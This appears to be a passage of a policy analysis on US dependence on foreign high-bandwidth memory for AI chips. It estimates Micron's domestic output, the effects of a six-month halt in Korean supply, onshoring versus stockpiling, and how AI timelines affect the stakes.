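Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions to the world's AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. The bandwidth of the HBM shipped with AI chips has grown faster, by 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year.

Demand for HBM wafers grows much more slowly than demand for HBM bits. TrendForce expects HBM to take 22 percent of the three big makers' DRAM wafers at the end of 2026 and 30 percent a year later, but only 9 and then 13 percent of DRAM bits. Total DRAM bit supply should grow 24 percent in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *2027科技產業大預測／DRAM 供給緊張延續*, so HBM bits would grow by about 80 percent. Samsung's HBM wafers would grow by about 40 percent. Newer nodes fit more bits on a wafer, and faster data wires raise bandwidth without using more silicon. Even so, new American fabs could not match wafer growth of 40 percent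 a year.

The main doubt is about money. By mid-2026, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on trend to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Memory prices have added to the strain. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecast that the big cloud companies would raise capital spending by 98 percent in 2026 and another 50 percent in 2027, with memory (including flash) rising from 47 to 68 percent of the total.

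Those two forecasts together imply that spending on everything except memory would fall by about 9 percent in 2027. If total spending was 100 in 2025, it would be 198 in 2026, with 105 going to things other than memory, and 297 in 2027, with 95 going to them. Memory is useless without processors and buildings, so prices, order volumes or the forecast itself will probably have to change. The Korean brokerage KB Securities makes a less extreme forecast, with memory at 57 percent of AI investment in 2027, according to Kim, in *AI spending surge could trigger unprecedented memory chip shortage, KB Securities warns*. By its figures, spending on everything else would still grow by about 15 percent.

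聯合新聞網's *HBM供應吃緊 上修2027年價格展望 預估ASP年增達121%* reported that AI chip designers are also considering eight-die HBM stacks instead of twelve-die ones for 2027. This would cut the DRAM in each stack by a third and let the same number of wafers supply more accelerators. TrendForce attributes the change to scarce supply and high costs, and sees no weakening of demand for computing. If it is right, chip designers would return to taller stacks once HBM became easier to get.

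Memory forecasts also have a poor record at turning points. In November 2018 the industry's statistics body, WSTS, forecast that memory revenue would fall 0.3 percent in 2019, but it fell 32.6 percent, according to Silicon Almanac's *HBM in two pages*. That error is a reason for caution about extrapolating the present boom into the 2030s.

A slump would bring the third level closer by reducing the amount of HBM that data centres need. But it would also give Micron and SK hynix a reason to postpone their American plants, as Micron did with ID1 in 2023, and so delay the first two levels.

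### What 40 percent of Micron's DRAM would cover

Micron's long-term goal is to make 40 percent of its DRAM in the United States. In July Micron said that its enlarged plan to spend more than $250 billion in the country through 2035 supports this goal, but did not say what year it expects to reach it. CNA included Micron's $3 billion for American suppliers in the total, while a company spokesperson told Manufacturing Dive that the money was separate.

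Spread over ten years, $250 billion is $25 billion a year, about half of what Micron will spend worldwide in fiscal 2027. A company that puts half its investment in one country and already owns large fabs elsewhere could plausibly end up with 40 percent of its output in that country. The $250 billion also covers research, so less than half of Micron's spending will go to production in the United States.

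Estimates of Micron's share of world DRAM revenue vary by quarter and by source. The Korea Times' *Samsung extends lead in global DRAM market with 39% share* (2026) put it at 23.3 percent in the second quarter of 2026, while Counterpoint put it at 25 percent. TrendForce put it at 20.6 percent in the third quarter. Forty percent of a share between 20 and 25 percent is 8 to 10 percent of the world's DRAM. Revenue share is only a rough guide to share of wafer output, because prices differ between products and contracts.

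Suppose, then, that the world makes 100 DRAM wafers in 2027 and that the share of revenue is a fair guide to wafers.

- The three big makers account for 88 of the 100 and use 30 percent of theirs for HBM, which is about 26 wafers.
- The four American chip designers take 90 percent of the HBM, or about 24 wafers.
- Data centres in the United States take 60 percent of that, or about 14 wafers.

| How Micron uses its US wafers | US wafers for HBM | Share of US designers' need | Share of US data centres' need |
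|---|---|---|---|
| All for HBM | 8–10 | 33–42% | 57–71% |
| 30% for HBM, as in the rest of the industry | 2.4–3 | 10–13% | 17–21% |

Even if Micron met its goal tomorrow, it would supply about a fifth of the HBM that American data centres need, unless it stopped making ordinary DRAM in the United States. It has little reason to stop, because ordinary DRAM has recently earned more per wafer. AI servers also use a lot of ordinary DRAM, so AI consumes more memory than the 14 wafers account for.

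The goal is also years away. Judging from Samsung's HBM output and HBM's share of wafers, the three big makers start about two million wafers a month. This fits Herald Business's figure of 650,000 to 700,000 for Samsung alone. With the smaller makers included, 8 to 10 percent of world output is 185,000 to 230,000 wafers a month, or three to four fabs of 60,000. Micron would need both Idaho fabs and at least the first Clay fab, which would take until the early 2030s. If it also needed a second Clay fab, that would take until about 2035. By then HBM will probably take a larger share of wafers. If it took 40 percent instead of 30, Micron's whole American output would cover only 42 to 53 percent of what the data centres need.

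### Silicon, indium and machines from abroad

The fifth premise, that American fabs will also need foreign suppliers, is the easiest to establish. It matters less than it seems to because some inputs are much easier to store than others.

Blank silicon wafers are the clearest case of progress, because Micron's supply deal with GlobalWafers should give it a large source in Texas. Micron (2026) cautioned that the deal still depended on definitive agreements and approvals. Blank wafers also keep well in storage. Two Idaho fabs that together start 120,000 wafers a month would need 720,000 for half a year. Those wafers would weigh about 92 tonnes without their boxes, and Micron could store them in one warehouse.

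Work on mineral supply is at an earlier stage. In the autumn, Micron agreed to fund Indium Corporation, an American materials company, to restart refining of critical minerals in Rome, New York. Indium is used in solders and in materials that carry heat away from chips. Micron said the investment would reduce its reliance on refining capacity controlled by a few places in the world, but gave no volumes or start date. A fab uses small amounts of these minerals, so a stock of refined metal would last a long time.

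Chemicals are harder to store. Japanese companies make most of the advanced photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that a lithography machine exposes. It keeps for only months, so an American fab that lost its Japanese suppliers would run short of photoresist well before it ran out of silicon.

If Dutch exports stopped, Micron could keep printing wafers with the EUV machines it already owns until they needed parts or engineers that only ASML can provide. But it could not add capacity or easily move to a newer node. Packaging plants would face the same limits. Korean, Dutch, Singaporean and Japanese companies supply most of the machines that bond HBM dies, and Korea's Hanmi Semiconductor is among the largest suppliers. If Korean supply stopped, the United States would lose both Korean memory and some of the machines it needs to replace that memory.

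The United States and its foreign suppliers depend on each other for chipmaking tools. Korean and Taiwanese fabs use etching, deposition and inspection machines from the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and ASML makes the light source for its EUV machines in San Diego. No country could build a leading-edge DRAM fab alone today, so independence in tools is the hardest level of independence to reach. It is also the least urgent, because the United States has more bargaining power over its tool suppliers than over its HBM suppliers.

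### When each window could close

The dates below are estimates based on the construction schedules and wafer calculations. The gaps between the columns matter more than any single year.

| Level | Early | Central | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some domestic output | 2029 | 2031 | 2034 |
| Enough for defence | 2030 | 2032 | 2035 |
| Enough for US AI demand | 2035 | After 2040 | No date on present plans |
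| Independence in tools and materials | Mid-2040s | No date | No date |

The early date for some domestic output assumes that Micron starts an American packaging plant in January 2027 and builds it as fast as the one in Singapore. In the central case, Micron waits until ID2 is complete at the end of 2028 and then needs 24 to 41 months. In the late case, ID2 is delayed by two years, as ID1 was, and Micron then takes 41 months, the longest of the Indiana estimates. Domestic output could also come from SK hynix if it decides to make DRAM in Ohio, though probably not before 2032.

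Because defence volumes are tiny, the military's dates are each one year later, to allow for qualification. The military would also need American accelerator packaging and base dies. Arizona should have the packaging by about 2029, and the military could stockpile the base dies.

American fabs could meet US AI demand for HBM by the early date only if demand for HBM bits stays at its 2027 level, denser nodes cut the wafers needed by a third to about 220,000 a month, and Micron has four American fabs running by 2035 and uses all of them for HBM. This combination is unlikely because Micron would have to keep building through an AI bust. In the central case, the need for wafers grows 10 percent a year from 2027, a quarter of the pace expected that year. By 2040 American data centres would need about 1.1 million wafers a month, which is the output of 19 fabs, while Micron plans six.

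The early date for independence in tools is based on the history of EUV lithography, which took about two decades to go from research to volume production. An American programme that started in 2027 and went somewhat faster, because the physics is now known, might finish in the mid-2040s. Congress has not funded anything on that scale.

### If Korean supply stopped for six months

Suppose that Korean memory exports suddenly stop for the second half of 2027, because of a conflict or a disaster, and that the same happens in 2031. The table shows what could replace them, as a share of the HBM that the world's accelerator makers would have used during each six-month stoppage.

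| Source of HBM | 2027 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Micron's normal output | 20% | 20% |
| Stocks outside Korea | 8–33% | 8–33% |
| Korean wafers stored in Indiana | 0% | 0–3% |
| Micron wafers switched from ordinary DRAM | 0–2% | 0–2% |
| Total | 28–55% | 28–58% |

Micron's 20 percent share follows from the UBS forecast for 2027. The 2031 column is based on the same share and on the industry's HBM wafers growing 10 percent a year to about 890,000 a month.

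Stocks are the least certain entry. KB Securities estimated that Samsung and SK hynix had less than ten days of memory in stock in the third quarter of 2026. Those chips would be stuck in Korea, so the usable stock is the HBM already at TSMC, in transit or held by chip designers. The figure of two weeks' to two months' use for this stock is an assumption. Finished accelerators would also help. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that about 700,000 of Nvidia's older H200 processors were in inventory at the start of 2026.

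Micron could do little to raise its output within six months. According to Evertiq, it had already agreed to sell the vast majority of its 2027 HBM, so one customer could get more only if another got less. Micron could switch wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM, but a wafer started on the day the supply stopped would take five months to become a finished stack. In 2031 the two Idaho fabs might have 84,000 ordinary DRAM wafers a month to switch, but only one month's worth would be finished within six months, less than 2 percent of the world's need. If the stoppage lasted a year, seven months' worth would be finished, or about 5 percent.

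American plants therefore barely change the total. Micron's Idaho wafers count in 2031, but only as part of the company's 20 percent share, and six months of Korean wafers stored in Indiana would cover at most 3 percent of the world's need.

The American government could change who gets Micron's stacks. Micron's fifth of the world's HBM would meet about 37 percent of the demand from data centres in the United States. The Defense Production Act lets the president put government orders ahead of others, and a president might stretch it to favour American buyers. In 2027 this would work only if Taiwan kept exporting, because that is where Micron stacks its HBM and TSMC mounts it on processors. By 2031 Micron might have an American packaging line, and plants in Arizona should be able to mount at least some of the stacks.

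AI chip designers could also stretch a limited memory supply by using shorter stacks. An eight-die stack uses two-thirds as many dies as a twelve-die stack, so a supply that met 40 percent of the need with twelve-die stacks would equip 60 percent of the accelerators with eight-die stacks, though each would have less memory. The designers would need to have qualified the shorter stacks beforehand.

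The effect on AI computing would be large but temporary. Computers already in data centres would keep running, and the shortage would reduce only additions. If additions grow 2.5-fold a year and no chips retire, six months of normal additions raise total capacity by 58 percent. With only 28 to 55 percent of the HBM, capacity would grow by 16 to 32 percent. The world would then have 17 to 26 percent less AI computing capacity than expected after six months, a setback of about two and a half to four months.

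Recovery time depends on what stopped. If only transport failed and the fabs kept running, half a year's output of stacks would be waiting in Korea when transport resumed. If the fabs stopped and lost the wafers in process, the first new stacks would take another five months, for a total gap of eleven months. Damage to tools could make the gap much longer. Ordinary memory would run short at the same time because the same two companies have two-thirds of the DRAM market. Accelerators are of little use without servers, which need that memory.

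### Onshore, spread or stockpile

American officials mostly want to bring memory production home, but they disagree about how to do it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in June 2025, in a statement that Micron published, that the company's investment would bring "the full spectrum of memory chip production back to the United States". In *President Trump Secures $200B Investment from Micron Technology for Memory Chip Manufacturing*, the U.S. Department of Commerce credited the administration with restoring American leadership in chipmaking. Trade Representative Greer argues that the president's trade policy gives companies the incentive to build in America, while Senator Chuck Schumer, a Democrat from New York, credits the CHIPS Act's grants and tax credits.

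Onshoring can close the first two windows in the early 2030s. No announced plan would meet all US AI demand for memory, and onshoring would not help in a crisis in 2027. The best argument for it is that a plant in Idaho would survive events that cut off Asia, including Taiwan.

In 2022 Janet Yellen, then Treasury Secretary, argued for "friend-shoring", in which allies that trust each other share supply chains so that no rival can cut them off. She took the idea to Seoul that July. Micron, with plants in four countries, does something similar. If Korean supply stopped, HBM from Hiroshima and Singapore would help as much as HBM from Boise, and companies can expand existing Asian sites sooner than they can open new American ones.

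Korea makes most HBM, so much of the supply risk lies in an allied country. Spreading production among allies would mean persuading Samsung and SK hynix to build DRAM fabs in Japan, for example, which is no easier than persuading them to build in Ohio.

Chinese buyers have gone furthest with stockpiling. Samsung shipped an estimated seven million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, just before new American export controls cut them off, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). That is enough for about 875,000 accelerators with eight stacks each. The stacks cost about $1.4 billion, or $200 each.

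The same policy would now cost the United States much more. IT之家's *TrendForce 预测：NAND 价格 2027Q2 有望下跌* reports that TrendForce expects the price of HBM4 to rise from $2.05 a gigabit in 2026 to between $3 and $5.50 in 2027. A 36-gigabyte stack would then cost $860 to $1,580. A six-month supply of HBM for all American data centres would be about 61 million stacks and cost $53 billion to $97 billion, more than the $39 billion of manufacturing grants in the CHIPS Act. Buying it during a shortage would keep accelerators off the market, and the stock would soon be outdated.

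A defence stockpile with a full year of HBM for 50,000 accelerators would cost $350 million to $630 million, a small part of the price of one fab. It could in practice end defence's dependence on foreign memory several years before any American plant does. The government would have to store finished accelerators as well as bare stacks, or keep American accelerator packaging available, because the stacks are useless on their own.

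### AI timelines

How much the windows matter depends on when AI becomes powerful enough for a computing shortage to have strategic consequences, and published forecasts differ by decades. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes AI systems overtaking the best human AI researchers during 2027. A late 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues found a median forecast of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task.

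If the scenario is close to right, the decisive years will pass before any of the four windows closes. The computers used in those years will contain memory from Korea, Taiwan and Japan, and ID1 will have produced only its first wafers. The useful measures would be ones that work within months, such as larger HBM inventories at TSMC, agreements on who gets Micron's output, and the defence of Korea and Taiwan.

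If decisive AI arrives in the early or middle 2030s, American-made HBM could probably meet the needs of the US military but only a modest part of the needs of US data centres. Under the central estimate, most of the HBM in American data centres would come from abroad even if decisive AI arrived on the survey's median date. Longer timelines leave time for projects that no company has announced. For example, a fab decided on in 2035 could be in volume production by 2041.
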